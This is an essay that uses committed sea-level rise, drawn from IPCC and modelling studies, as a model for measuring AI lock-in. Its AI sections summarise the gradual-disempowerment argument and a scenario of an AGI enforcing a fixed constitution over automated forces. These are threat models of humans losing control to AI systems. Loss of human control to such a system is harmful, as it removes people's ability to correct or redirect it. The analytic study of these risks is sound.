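# Committed sea-level rise and irreversibility as a model for measuring AI lock-in

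## Sea-level rise already set in motion, and reliance on AI that is hard to undo

Committed sea-level rise is the future rise that past greenhouse-gas emissions will cause. Climate scientists calculate it separately from the rise that tide gauges and satellites already record, because the sea responds to warming very slowly and today's readings show only the beginning of the effect. AI lock-in, a looser term, refers to arrangements involving artificial intelligence that have become very costly or slow to change. Some of these may resemble sea-level rise in that people make a decision now, and most of its effect on what they can still do for themselves arrives years later. Whether anyone could calculate that delayed effect in advance is an open question.

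The standard authority on climate is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988 under the United Nations. It assesses published research but does none of its own. Volunteer scientists have written its assessment reports for policymakers roughly every six years since 1990, and they grade their confidence in most of their findings. *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, by Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, is the sea-level chapter of the latest full assessment, from 2021.

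### Why the sea rises, and why it rises late

Sea level rises mainly because seawater expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. Melting sea ice hardly matters, since floating ice already displaces its own weight. Fox-Kemper and colleagues put the rise between 1901 and 2018 at about 0.20 metres, with expansion accounting for 38 per cent and glaciers for 41 per cent. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica contributed less over that period, but they hold far more ice than all the glaciers together, and their contribution was four times larger in 2010–2019 than in 1992–1999. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, reports in *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) that the sea rose 4.75 millimetres a year from 2012 to 2025, up from 2.65 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2011.

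Each of these processes lags behind the warming that drives it. WMO's *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026) reports that more than 91 per cent of the excess heat in the climate system goes into the ocean and only about 1 per cent into the air. Surface water warms within years, but deep-ocean circulation takes centuries to carry the heat down, and the water keeps expanding all that time. As a result, the choice between high and low emissions will make no real difference to deep-ocean warming until about 2040.

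A glacier gains snow at the top and loses ice lower down. When the air warms, the glacier loses more than it gains and shrinks until the two balance again. This adjustment, called the response time, takes from a few years to a few hundred, so glaciers would keep losing ice for at least several decades even if temperatures stopped rising today. Ice sheets respond even more slowly. Their ice flows outward in streams, many of which end in floating shelves that hold the streams back. When warm water thins a shelf from below, the ice behind it can speed up. Fox-Kemper and colleagues expect, with medium confidence, that sustained warming of 3 to 5°C would cause Greenland to lose nearly all its ice and West Antarctica to lose all of its own over several thousand years.

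Because of the lag, projections that stop at 2050 make emissions seem to matter little to sea level. The chapter's central projections for 2050 are 0.18 metres above the 1995–2014 average on its lowest emissions path and 0.23 metres on its highest. For 2100, they are 0.38 and 0.77 metres.

### Realised and committed change

A bag of ice left on a kitchen counter for ten minutes holds a spoonful of water. That water is the realised change, which anyone can observe. Nearly all the ice is still solid, but it will also melt if the bag stays there. That future melting is the committed change.

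Any estimate of how much more of the ice will melt depends on an assumption about what happens next. If the bag stays on the counter in a warm kitchen, all of the ice will melt. If somebody puts it back in the freezer, very little more will. Both estimates can be correct because they rest on different assumptions, which are called commitment scenarios. The estimate also depends on when the water is measured, such as after half an hour or in the evening, and that date is called the horizon. For the sea, the scenario might be that all emissions stop in a given year, and the horizon might be 2300 or two thousand years from now. WMO's *Deep emission cuts before mid-century...* (2025) gives around 0.6 metres of later rise from the emissions that current policies imply for 2020 to 2090, and calls rising seas irreversible on human time scales.

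Climate scientists can make such calculations partly because they can already measure a sign of the delayed change. The Earth takes in more energy from the sun than it sends back to space, and as long as it does, the warming is unfinished. WMO added this energy imbalance to its key indicators in its report on 2025, when the imbalance was the highest since observations began in 1960.

### Delegation and three kinds of lock-in

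Delegation means handing an AI system a task or decision that people used to carry out. Much of it is easy to reverse. For example, a firm that has let an AI system draft its letters for a month can go back to drafting them itself. Writers on AI use the word "lock-in" for at least three different conditions in which going back is hard, and conflating them causes much confusion.

The most familiar kind of lock-in is dependence on a supplier, which economists call vendor lock-in. For example, a benefits office that uses an AI system to assess claims would find it expensive to move to a competitor if its records were in the supplier's format, its staff were used to the supplier's software and its contract had four years to run. *What is lock in*, an online essay about much larger cases, uses this idea as one model of how a situation can get stuck.

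Skill lock-in is the loss of the human ability to do the task. The office's experienced assessors retire or find other work, and nobody trains new ones. After some years the office could cancel its contract without penalty and still be unable to assess a claim. A new supplier would not help, because the office would have no trained assessors. The natural measure is recovery time, which is how long the office would need before it could again do the work to a stated standard without the AI system. The loss can begin before the AI system does the work, if people stop paying to develop human skills because they expect AI to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". How fast skills fade in practice is an empirical question.

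Value lock-in concerns whole societies over centuries or longer. Its best-known treatment is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, published by the research organisation Forethought. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argue that people could use it to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. They count a feature of the future as locked in when large uncertainty about it gives way to a much smaller set of possibilities. They claim that such lock-in would be feasible, and mostly leave aside how likely it is.

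The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), retells how this might work. A dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it authority over automated police and armed forces. It stores copies of the system in many places and periodically reloads the original to check whether the working versions have drifted. MacAskill finds "lock-in" an awkward name for this because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas the rulers of such a society could change course but never would.

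An organisation can suffer supplier lock-in without skill lock-in, or the reverse, and neither necessarily leads to value lock-in. But lost skill may still lead to lost control of the future. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, which studies lock-in risk, lists gradual disempowerment as one route to that outcome.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any takeover, through ordinary decisions that each look sensible, whereas most older accounts of AI catastrophe center on a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues' argument has six steps.

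1. People live within large systems, chiefly the economy, the state and culture, which serve human preferences tolerably well. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Human influence over these systems takes two forms. One is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other comes from the systems' need for human labour and thought, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.
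3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both forms of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that grow rich on automated work can buy political influence, and then use it to obtain laws that favour more automation.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues class this as an existential catastrophe.

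Much depends on the claim that people are protected because they are needed. Pensioners are a possible counterexample, since they do no paid work but keep their votes, property and considerable political weight. The reply is that votes and property rights depend on a state that needs most of its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and nobody knows how those rights would fare if the state needed almost none of its citizens. This worry seems fair, but it rests on reasoning and historical parallels because the full process has never occurred.

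Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, but deny that delegation alone would cause it. People may retain real decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement, and the danger becomes existential only if they lose these too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so a long stall would weaken them.

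### Harm without an event

The usual way to assess a risk is to list the possible bad events, estimate the probability and harm of each, multiply the two and add up the results. Insurers price fire risk this way. Much writing on AI risk takes the same approach, even when its subject is irreversibility. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026), for example, starts from the probability that any one action by an AI system contributes to an irreversible loss. If every action has the same probability p and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, ten thousand actions give a chance of about 1 per cent and a million actions give 63 per cent. This calculation is a good way to show how rare failures add up, but it still represents the loss as an event that either occurs or does not.

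Now suppose that the benefits office closes its training scheme for assessors in 2026. That year, claims move faster and costs fall. A risk manager's table of possible events and their probabilities would include a system outage, a data breach and perhaps a run of wrong decisions, but it would omit the closure because nobody has been harmed. Yet unless someone later acts to prevent it, the closure means that by about 2036 the office will have no one able to take over in an outage.

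The risk manager could stretch the table to fit by defining an event, "no capable assessors in 2036", and giving it a probability of 90 per cent. That is legitimate, but estimating the probability would require working out how quickly assessors leave and how long it takes to train new ones, which is the calculation of delayed response that the event model was meant to avoid. The resulting number would also combine the loss that past decisions have already made likely with the loss that depends on future decisions, and someone deciding what to do next needs to know the two separately.

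Flood risk shows that the two kinds of reckoning can be used together. A storm surge is an event to which an insurer can assign a probability. The higher sea under the storm is a slow consequence of earlier emissions, and it makes flooding more likely. If tides, storms and waves stay as they are, Fox-Kemper and colleagues expect water levels that used to occur once a century to occur at least once a year at about 19 to 31 per cent of tide gauges by 2050. An insurer who ignored the committed rise would underestimate the risk of flooding even if the storm probabilities were right.

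A committed-change measure for reliance on AI would need a commitment scenario, such as no further delegation after a given date, together with a response time, a horizon, a test of irreversibility and a realistic range of uncertainty. It may not work as well for AI as it does for sea level, because people can change course in a way the ocean cannot. The managers of an office, for example, can notice that they are losing their assessors and hire more.

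### Looking for an existing estimate

Nobody appears to have published a committed-change figure for AI. A single search of preprints posted since June 2025 found none, but it did not cover journals or the wider web, so one may exist. Apart from the event-based work on irreversibility, the nearest result was *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns robots that pass instructions to one another. It sorts single physical actions by how far anyone can undo them, from moving a cup to making a surgical incision. It also measures scope creep, the share of the actions allowed to the last robot in a chain that fall outside the permission a person first gave. This measure shows how small delegations accumulate, but only up to the present.

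Kulveit and colleagues address a closer subject. They propose tracking how much influence people still have, with indicators such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These indicators would all measure change that has already happened, so a society could score well on every one of them in the year it stopped training the people it would need to take the work back from AI.

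## How emissions up to a given year become a sea-level figure for 2300

Any figure for committed sea-level rise starts from a commitment scenario. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines climate change commitment as future change that people cannot avoid because of inertia in physical and socio-economic systems. Climate scientists use at least five commitment scenarios, which can give very different amounts of unavoidable change for the same starting year.

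### Five commitment scenarios

Carbon dioxide in the air behaves somewhat like water in a bath with a slow drain. Emissions are the tap, the concentration is the water level, and the ocean and land are the drain because they absorb part of what people emit.

In the constant-concentration scenario, the water level stays where it is. Because the drain is open, the tap has to run as fast as the water drains, so emissions fall steeply but do not stop. In the constant-emissions scenario, the tap stays as it is, and the level keeps rising because water comes in faster than it drains. Climate modellers calculated both cases in 2005, freezing either concentrations or emissions at their values for 2000. With constant concentrations, the world eventually warmed by a further 0.2 to a little over 1°C, and the sea rose by about 10 centimetres a century (with a range of about 1 to 30). With constant emissions,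 warming reached 2 to almost 6°C by 2400 without levelling off, and the sea rose by about 25 centimetres a century (with a range of about 7 to more than 50).

In a zero-emissions scenario, emissions stop and the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere then falls slowly. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, credit Hare and Meinshausen with introducing this idea in 2006, and Matthews and Caldeira with the version for carbon dioxide alone in 2008. In a pledged-emissions scenario, emissions follow governments' pledges for as long as those last and then drop to zero. Nauels, Gütschow and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing long-term sea-level rise to Paris Agreement emission pledges*, used the pledges for the years to 2030, assumed zero greenhouse-gas emissions afterwards and estimated about 1 metre of rise by 2300, which later work has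 lowered. They acknowledge that no real energy system could stop emitting so abruptly, and treat their result as a lower bound on what will happen.

The last scenario leaves out emissions and holds warming at a fixed level, such as 2°C above the pre-industrial temperature, for the whole period. The IPCC's 2,000-year figures use this assumption. It works well for sea level because ice and ocean water respond to temperature, not directly to emissions. But estimating the effect of a particular decade of emissions requires working out the warming separately.

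The IPCC's 2007 report gave prominence to the constant-concentration figure, and according to MacDougall and colleagues, many readers mistakenly attributed the extra warming to past emissions. Most of it comes from the future emissions that would keep the concentration from falling. In *Climate change commitments*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2010) welcomes a letter by Matthews and Weaver that separates the inertia of the climate from the inertia of society, and notes that "climate change commitment" often referred to the constant-concentration case.

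A commitment figure for AI could go wrong in the same way. "No further delegation after 2026" is ambiguous, and for the benefits office it could mean that the AI system keeps assessing 70 per cent of claims. Holding the share at 70 per cent takes repeated new decisions, such as renewing the licence and not replacing assessors who retire. The skill the office loses in 2032 would then result partly from what its managers do in 2030, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to delegation up to 2026.

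### Why the air stops warming and the sea keeps rising

Suppose that all carbon dioxide emissions stop. Two slow processes then pull the surface temperature in opposite directions. The ocean has been absorbing heat, which has kept the surface cooler than it would otherwise be at that concentration. As the deep water warms, the ocean takes up less heat, and the surface warms further. At the same time the ocean and the land continue to absorb carbon, so the concentration falls and the greenhouse effect weakens, which cools the surface. MacDougall and colleagues write the balance as:

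λT = −R ∫ (f_O / C) dt − R ∫ (f_L / C) dt − ε(N − N₀)

Here T is the temperature change since emissions stopped, and λ is the extra heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. The ocean and the land absorb carbon at the rates f_O and f_L, C is the amount of carbon in the air, and R converts a proportional fall in carbon dioxide into lost heating. N is the planet's current heat uptake, nearly all of it by the ocean, N₀ is its value when emissions stopped, and ε adjusts for how strongly ocean heat uptake affects the surface. The two carbon terms are normally negative, and the heat term is positive because N falls below N₀ over time.

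The equation does not require these terms to cancel, so MacDougall and colleagues used eighteen models, nine full-scale and nine simpler, to test how nearly they do. In the main experiment, the carbon dioxide concentration rose by 1 per cent a year until total emissions reached 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and emissions then dropped to zero. Fifty years later, the average temperature change was −0.07°C, with a range across models from −0.36 to 0.29°C. This suggests that most of the warming carbon dioxide will cause has happened by the time emissions end.

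Some of the models behind this average kept warming for decades to millennia, while others cooled substantially. An earlier run of one full-scale model cooled for some decades, then warmed again, and ended 0.5°C warmer after a thousand years. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* covers only carbon dioxide. If other emissions stop too, the loss of aerosols (fine particles, most of which reflect sunlight) causes initial warming, and the decline of other greenhouse gases then causes slower cooling. A newer analysis, *Revised Estimates of Post-Net Zero CO2 Temperature Changes*, filters out decade-to-decade variability and finds a median change of −0.18°C after fifty years for carbon dioxide alone, with a range from −0.44 to 0.04°C. This suggests slight cooling is more likely than continued warming, at least for the first half-century.

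The sea keeps rising after the temperature levels off, because the temperature is still high. Glaciers keep shrinking towards a new balance, and the deep ocean keeps taking up heat and expanding. A few tenths of a degree of cooling would slow both processes somewhat, but the surface would still be far warmer than when the ice and the deep ocean were last in balance with it.

### The delayed response as an equation

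Mengel, Levermann and colleagues (2016), in *Future sea level rise constrained by observations and long-term commitment*, describe this lag with one short equation:

dS/dt = (S* − S) / τ

S is the rise so far. S* is the rise that the sea would eventually reach if the temperature stayed as it is now, which makes it the same quantity as the commitment at a fixed warming level. The response time τ, in years, sets the pace. The equation makes the sea rise at a speed proportional to the distance it still has to go, so it moves fastest at first and slows as it approaches S*. If the temperature changes, S* changes too and the sea pursues the new target. If the temperature stays constant, the solution is:

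S(t) = S* − (S* − S₀) e^(−t/τ)

where S₀ is the rise already realised at the start.

In an invented example, S* is 3 metres, τ is 1,000 years and the sea has risen 0.2 metres by 2025. The remaining rise is 2.8 metres, so the sea rises by 2.8 millimetres in the first year. By 2300, after 275 years, 76 per cent of the remaining rise is still to come, because e^(−0.275) is about 0.76. The rise by then is 3 − 2.8 × 0.76, or about 0.87 metres, and about 2.1 metres will come after 2300. Half of the 2.8 metres takes about 690 years, and after 2,000 years the total rise is about 2.6 metres. A government that plans for 0.87 metres has the right figure for 2300 but has not planned for the full 3 metres.

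The same case shows why the early record is a poor guide to the final sea level. If S* is 5.8 metres and τ is 2,000 years, the sea again rises by 2.8 millimetres in the first year, because 5.6 metres divided by 2,000 is the same as 2.8 divided by 1,000. By 2300 it has risen to 0.92 metres, only 5 centimetres more than before. The two futures would be hard to distinguish in tide-gauge records for a long time, though one ends almost twice as high as the other. Measurements of the first few years of fading skill in the benefits office would have the same problem, since they would fit both a modest loss that is soon over and a severe one that takes decades.

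Mengel and colleagues avoid the problem by taking S* from other evidence. Simulations spanning thousands of years, checked where possible against traces of ancient climates, give the long-term rise for each degree of warming. With S* fixed, the researchers choose the τ that best reproduces the observed rise over the past century. For AI, there is not yet an obvious equivalent to the evidence from ancient climates.

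### One equation, several response times

The sea does not have a single τ. Mengel and colleagues fit the equation separately to the four main contributions:

| Contribution | Long-term rise, S* | Response time, τ |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion of seawater | 0.2–0.63 m per °C of warming | 82–1,290 years |
| Glaciers | levels off as the ice runs out | 98–295 years |
| Greenland, surface melt and snowfall | 0.05–0.21 m × (warming in °C)² | 99–927 years |
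| Antarctica, ice flowing into the sea | 1.0–1.5 m per °C of warming | 1,350–2,900 years |

At a constant temperature, the share of the remaining rise that arrives within 275 years depends only on τ. It is 75 per cent for a τ of 200 years, typical of glaciers, and 13 per cent for a τ of 2,000 years, typical of Antarctica. A single response time fitted to the total would therefore be too long for the glaciers and too short for Antarctica. It would also not capture the change in what drives the rise, because thermal expansion and glaciers dominated the last century, while Antarctica, which has the largest S* and the longest τ, has barely begun to contribute.

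S* does not always grow in proportion to warming either. For Greenland's surface, it grows roughly with the square of warming, so 2°C commits about four times as much sea-level rise as 1°C. For glaciers, it grows less than proportionally, because extra warming adds little once most of the ice has gone.

Two contributions do not fit the equation. Nobody had a usable estimate of S* for the ice that Greenland discharges directly into the sea, so Mengel and colleagues added up the effects of all past warming, giving older warming less weight. Warming from ten years ago counts about a fifth as much as last year's, and warming from a hundred years ago about a twenty-fifth as much. They simply scaled Antarctic snowfall with temperature, since it increases as the air warms and holds more moisture. The extra snowfall lowers sea level by 1.6 to 2.9 centimetres over this century.

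Mengel and colleagues fitted the contributions without using the record of total sea-level rise, so comparing their sum with that record is a fair test. The sum matches the record for the second half of the twentieth century but is too low for the first. They attribute the shortfall mainly to natural changes, including an early warming of the Arctic, that their method leaves out by design. The method also leaves out any process that no longer depends on temperature, such as a collapse of part of West Antarctica that may already have started. It assumes that each contribution moves toward a target level at a rate proportional to the remaining distance, and an ice sheet that has crossed a threshold does not behave this way.

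### From an emissions pathway to metres of sea

Ordinary projections of sea-level rise follow a whole pathway of emissions to 2100 or later. Most pathways still have substantial emissions late in the century, and these dominate the long-term rise, so the projections cannot show how much of it comes from the next ten or thirty years of emissions. Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) set out to isolate that share in *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas emissions*, the most detailed recent calculation.

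The researchers began with the five main pathways from the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which range from SSP1-1.9, consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, to SSP5-8.5, in which emissions stay very high. SSP2-4.5, in the middle, roughly resembles current policies. (SSP stands for shared socioeconomic pathway, and the last number refers to how strongly the climate is being heated in 2100.) They then made nine versions of each pathway, one for the start of each decade from 2020 to 2100, in which emissions of all the gases covered by the Kyoto Protocol (carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and the fluorinated gases) drop to zero on that date. With the five original pathways, this makes 50 scenarios.

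The scenarios phase out other pollutants along an exponential curve over 45 years, as the 2019 calculation for pledged emissions had already done. If sulphur dioxide emissions stopped at once, the reflective aerosols they form would vanish from the air very quickly, and the planet would warm suddenly for a reason unrelated to the question. The phase-out means these are not quite pure zero-emissions scenarios, but the compromise seems sensible, since the way the last aerosols disappear hardly affects the slow parts of the sea-level response.

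A full climate model with ocean and ice sheets would take far too long to run 50 such scenarios to 2300, so Nauels and colleagues used an emulator, a simple, fast model tuned to reproduce the results of complex ones. Their emulator, MAGICC, is a much later version of the one Hare and Meinshausen used in 2006. It converts emissions into concentrations, then concentrations into global temperature and ocean expansion. A connected sea-level module then calculates the rise from expansion, glaciers, the two ice sheets and water stored on land, using separate settings for each source.

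To represent uncertainty, they ran every scenario 600 times, for a total of 30,000 simulations. Each of the 600 runs combines a different plausible set of climate settings with randomly drawn settings for the sea-level components. For each scenario they report the median and a likely range, which contains the middle 66 per cent of the runs. They stop at 2300 because too few detailed simulations extend beyond that date to tune the emulator.

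### What the scenarios give for 2300

The table lists the median rise in 2300, in metres above the 1995–2014 average, for emissions that stop at the start of the year shown.

| Pathway | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 | 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 (1.5°C) | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| SSP1-2.6 (low) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| SSP2-4.5 (similar to current policies) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
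| SSP3-7.0 (high) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.93 |
| SSP5-8.5 (very high) | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 1.62 | 3.02 |

Emissions up to 2020 commit the world to 0.29 metres of sea-level rise by 2300, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.41. Roughly 5 centimetres of this had already happened between the middle of the baseline period and 2020. Another part comes from water that people move between land and sea, for example by pumping out groundwater, and cutting emissions would not affect it. Partly for this reason, Nauels and colleagues prefer to report how much later emissions add to the 2020 figure. Errors in the starting point also largely cancel out when one scenario is subtracted from another.

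On the current-policy pathway, stopping emissions in 2050 gives a sea-level rise of 0.58 metres (0.41 to 0.88) by 2300, and stopping in 2090 gives 1.08 metres (0.69 to 1.77). The 70 years of emissions from 2020 add about 0.79 metres, or a little over a centimetre for each year. On the 1.5°C pathway the same 70 years add 0.15 metres. The world could still avoid the difference of 0.64 metres, which the Met Office, the United Kingdom's national weather service, rounded to 0.6 metres when it publicised the study. The choice of pathway matters early, because 30 years of current policies from 2020 commit the world to more sea-level rise than 70 years on the 1.5°C pathway.

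Emissions between 2020 and 2030 add 7 centimetres to sea level in 2300 on the lowest pathway and 10 on the highest. The difference is small because all the pathways start from about the same level of emissions, and even very ambitious policies need years to bring it down. The decade still matters, because on the 1.5°C pathway its 7 centimetres are nearly half of what emissions from 2020 to 2090 add. The gap between the highest and lowest pathways grows to 0.34 metres for emissions up to 2050 and to more than 2.5 metres for emissions up to 2090.

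Nauels and colleagues found that each extra degree of peak warming adds more to sea-level rise in 2300 than the last, mainly because ice loss accelerates in a warmer world. This pattern appears only over several centuries, when the ice sheets have had time to respond. Beyond a peak of about 2.5°C, the upper end of the results increasingly passes 2 metres. For emissions that follow the very high pathway to 2090, the top of the 90 per cent range is about 7 metres.

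### The same commitment on different coasts

Local sea-level rise can differ greatly from the global average, and Nauels and colleagues calculated it for four coastal sites as illustrations. An ice sheet's gravity attracts the surrounding sea. When the sheet loses ice, the pull weakens and water moves away, so the sea falls near the ice sheet and rises by more than the global average far from it. Land is also still rising in some places and sinking in others because of the weight of ice sheets in the last ice age.

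New York's committed sea-level rise is well above the average. The land there is sinking, and Antarctica is far away, so the city gets more than its share of Antarctic meltwater. Greenland is close enough that its meltwater adds very little. Pago Pago, in American Samoa, also exceeds the average, in line with earlier findings that small Pacific island nations get around 10 per cent more. In Oslo, the land is rising fast enough that the sea falls relative to the city by 2300 if emissions follow the current-policy pathway and then stop at one of the cut-off dates shown. If emissions continue along the pathway, the sea rises relative to the city.

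These local results are less reliable than the global ones. They assume that the relation between global and local change stays the same for centuries, and they leave out most causes of sinking land, including groundwater pumping. In a low-lying delta, that omission could matter more than the emissions pathway.

### How far to trust the ice sheets

Nauels and colleagues acknowledge that the ice sheets are the weakest part of the calculation. An emulator can only reproduce the uncertainty in the simulations used to tune it, so if those simulations all miss a process, the 600 runs will miss it too, and nothing in the results will show that their range is too narrow. MAGICC includes threshold temperatures for some kinds of ice loss, but it cannot fully represent how West Antarctic glaciers respond to local warming. In *Rapid emissions cuts would avoid 64cm of 'locked in' sea level rise* (Tandon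 2025), a news report for the website Carbon Brief, Nauels says that scientists still do not fully understand how the ice sheets respond, but argues for estimating their response anyway because the risk is so large. Catia Domingues, an oceanographer not involved in the study, calls the method "clever and necessary".

The sudden stop in emissions also raises a question, because the simulations behind the emulator follow smooth pathways, and in none of them do emissions fall to zero in a single year. Nauels and colleagues tested the Greenland component on scenarios outside its tuning set, and it still performed well. They expect the other components to behave similarly but call for a systematic check, especially of the ice sheets. The sea's slow response helps by smoothing out the sudden change in emissions long before it reaches the ice.

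A second emulator, with different assumptions, gives some idea of how much the results depend on the choice of model. On the low pathway, SSP1-2.6, it produces a larger commitment than MAGICC because it responds less to cuts in emissions. On the higher pathways, MAGICC produces much faster Antarctic ice loss because Nauels and colleagues deliberately tuned it to include an unlikely but very damaging collapse. On the unbroken SSP5-8.5 pathway, MAGICC's likely range for Antarctica alone in 2300 is 4.7 to 10.05 metres, while the highest result in a recent comparison of detailed ice-sheet models was 6.9 metres.

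So the largest numbers in the table probably depend heavily on one contested view of Antarctica, and may be too high. The small ones may be too low, since MAGICC's projections are at the lower end of the IPCC's range when emissions are low. If that is also true when emissions stop in 2020, past emissions have committed the sea to somewhat more than 0.29 metres of rise.

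## How the IPCC reports long-term commitment, and how the estimates have changed

In 2021, the IPCC estimated in the sea-level chapter of its sixth assessment that emissions up to 2016 would raise the sea by 0.7 to 1.1 metres by 2300. A 2025 estimate puts the rise from emissions up to 2020 at 0.29 metres by the same year. The IPCC chapter also gives commitments of 2 to 3 metres and of 28 to 37 metres. All of these figures describe committed sea-level rise, but they differ in commitment scenario, time horizon and model, and a reader cannot interpret any of them without that information.

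### Commitment by degree of warming

Neither the IPCC's fifth assessment, from 2013, nor its 2019 special report on the ocean and frozen regions discussed how much sea-level rise past emissions had already made unavoidable. The IPCC covered the subject in one sentence in 2021, using ranges from a 2019 study by Nauels and colleagues. The estimated rise by 2300 is 0.7 to 1.1 metres from emissions up to 2016, and 0.8 to 1.4 metres with the emissions governments had pledged up to 2030 included.

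The IPCC gave far more space to committed sea-level rise at different levels of peak warming. The table shows those figures beside the IPCC's projections for 2100, all in metres above the 1995–2014 average.

| Warming above 1850–1900 | Rise by 2100 | Rise after 2,000 years | Rise after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.34–0.59 | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| 2°C | 0.40–0.69 | 2–6 | 8–13 |
| 3°C | 0.50–0.81 | 4–10 | 10–24 |
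| 4°C | 0.58–0.91 | 12–16 | 19–33 |
| 5°C | 0.68–1.05 | 19–22 | 28–37 |

The figures for 2100 are likely ranges for worlds that reach each level of warming in the last two decades of this century. The long-term figures are for peak warming, and they are not likely ranges. They span the results of two modelling studies, by Clark and colleagues (2016) and Van Breedam and colleagues (2020), so a narrow range means only that the two studies agree. The 19 to 22 metres at 5°C and the 4 to 10 metres at 3°C both come from these same two studies, so the narrower range at 5°C is not firmer evidence. At 1.5°C the IPCC had only Clark and colleagues' results. The two studies differ on how much of the water would come from Greenland and how much from Antarctica. The IPCC's chart of commitment against peak warming adds two more modelling studies, for a total of four.

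The 2013 assessment put the long-term commitment at 1 to 3 metres for each degree of warming. The newer studies give higher estimates, and the commitment grows faster than the warming. In Clark and colleagues' results, going from 1.5 to 2°C adds 1.4 to 2.3 metres over 2,000 years, or about 3 to 5 metres per degree.

### How far ahead the figure looks

At 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC's median projection for sea-level rise by 2100 is 0.44 metres. The projected range is about five to seven times as high after 2,000 years and about fifteen times as high after 10,000 years. The warming is much the same in all three cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from the time horizon.

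A larger commitment does not mean a faster rise. Two to three metres over 2,000 years averages 1 to 1.5 millimetres a year, less than half the average of 3.4 millimetres a year since satellite records began in 1993. The IPCC expects seawater to begin contracting slowly about 2,000 years after emissions end, but it expects melting ice sheets to keep the sea rising for 10,000 years under most scenarios.

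The 2021 assessment gives much less information about the years between 2100 and 4000. *The Need for Multi-Century Projections of Sea Level Rise* (Palmer and Weeks, 2024) describes how the IPCC gave local projections up to 2150 and then gave the long-term commitment as a global average, 2,000 and 10,000 years ahead. A city choosing a site for a harbour meant to last 300 years needs projections for the years in between. *Illustrative Multi-Centennial Projections of Global Mean Sea-Level Rise and Their Application* (Turner and colleagues, 2023) extends existing projections to 2500. By then, it projects a rise of 0.3 to 4.3 metres with low emissions and 1.0 to 7.6 metres with medium emissions, counting the middle 90 per cent of results. The upper ends of the two ranges are 1.6 metres apart in 2300 and 3.3 metres apart in 2500, so the apparent benefit of cutting emissions roughly doubles when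 the projections run two centuries longer.

The IPCC also estimated when the sea will pass a given height. It is likely to pass half a metre between about 2080 and 2170 with low emissions, and between about 2070 and 2090 with very high emissions. For one metre, the dates are between about 2150 and some point after 2300 with low emissions, and between about 2100 and 2150 with very high emissions. Someone who has to replace a sea wall may find a date more useful than a height. The managers of a benefits office that relies on an AI system might also prefer a date, because the year in which they will have too few assessors to cover an outage is easier to act on than the percentage of skill lost by 2040.

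### Confidence, likelihood and results kept apart

The IPCC grades its findings on two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the amount and quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, and "likely" means at least 66 per cent. The IPCC can also describe the evidence instead of assigning a confidence level, as it does for the 2,000-year figures, which it labels "medium agreement, limited evidence".

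For sea level in 2100, the likely range covers only processes that scientists can project with at least medium confidence. Even then, the IPCC warns, there is up to a 16 per cent chance the sea will rise above the top of the range. The most important process left out is marine ice cliff instability. When a floating ice shelf breaks up, it can leave an ice cliff in the sea that is too tall to support its own weight. The cliff collapses and may expose another behind it, so the ice sheet could retreat very fast. Scientists still dispute how readily this would happen.

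For 2300, the IPCC set out the results of four ways of treating the ice sheets, in metres above 1995–2014:

| Treatment of the ice sheets | Low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ice loss continues at its 2100 rate | 0.8–2.0 | 1.9–4.1 |
| The IPCC's own assessment of ice loss | 0.6–1.5 | 2.2–5.9 |
| Formal survey of expert opinion | 1.0–3.1 | 2.4–6.3 |
| Model with ice-cliff collapse in Antarctica | 1.4–2.1 | 9.5–16.2 |

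Taking these together with other published projections, the IPCC concluded that the sea will rise by 0.3 to 3.1 metres by 2300 with low emissions. With very high emissions, it expects 1.7 to 6.8 metres without ice-cliff collapse and up to 16 metres with it. It has low confidence in all of these ranges. Reporting the very-high-emissions figures separately shows that any rise above 6.8 metres depends on one disputed process, which a single range of 1.7 to 16 metres, though accurate, would have hidden.

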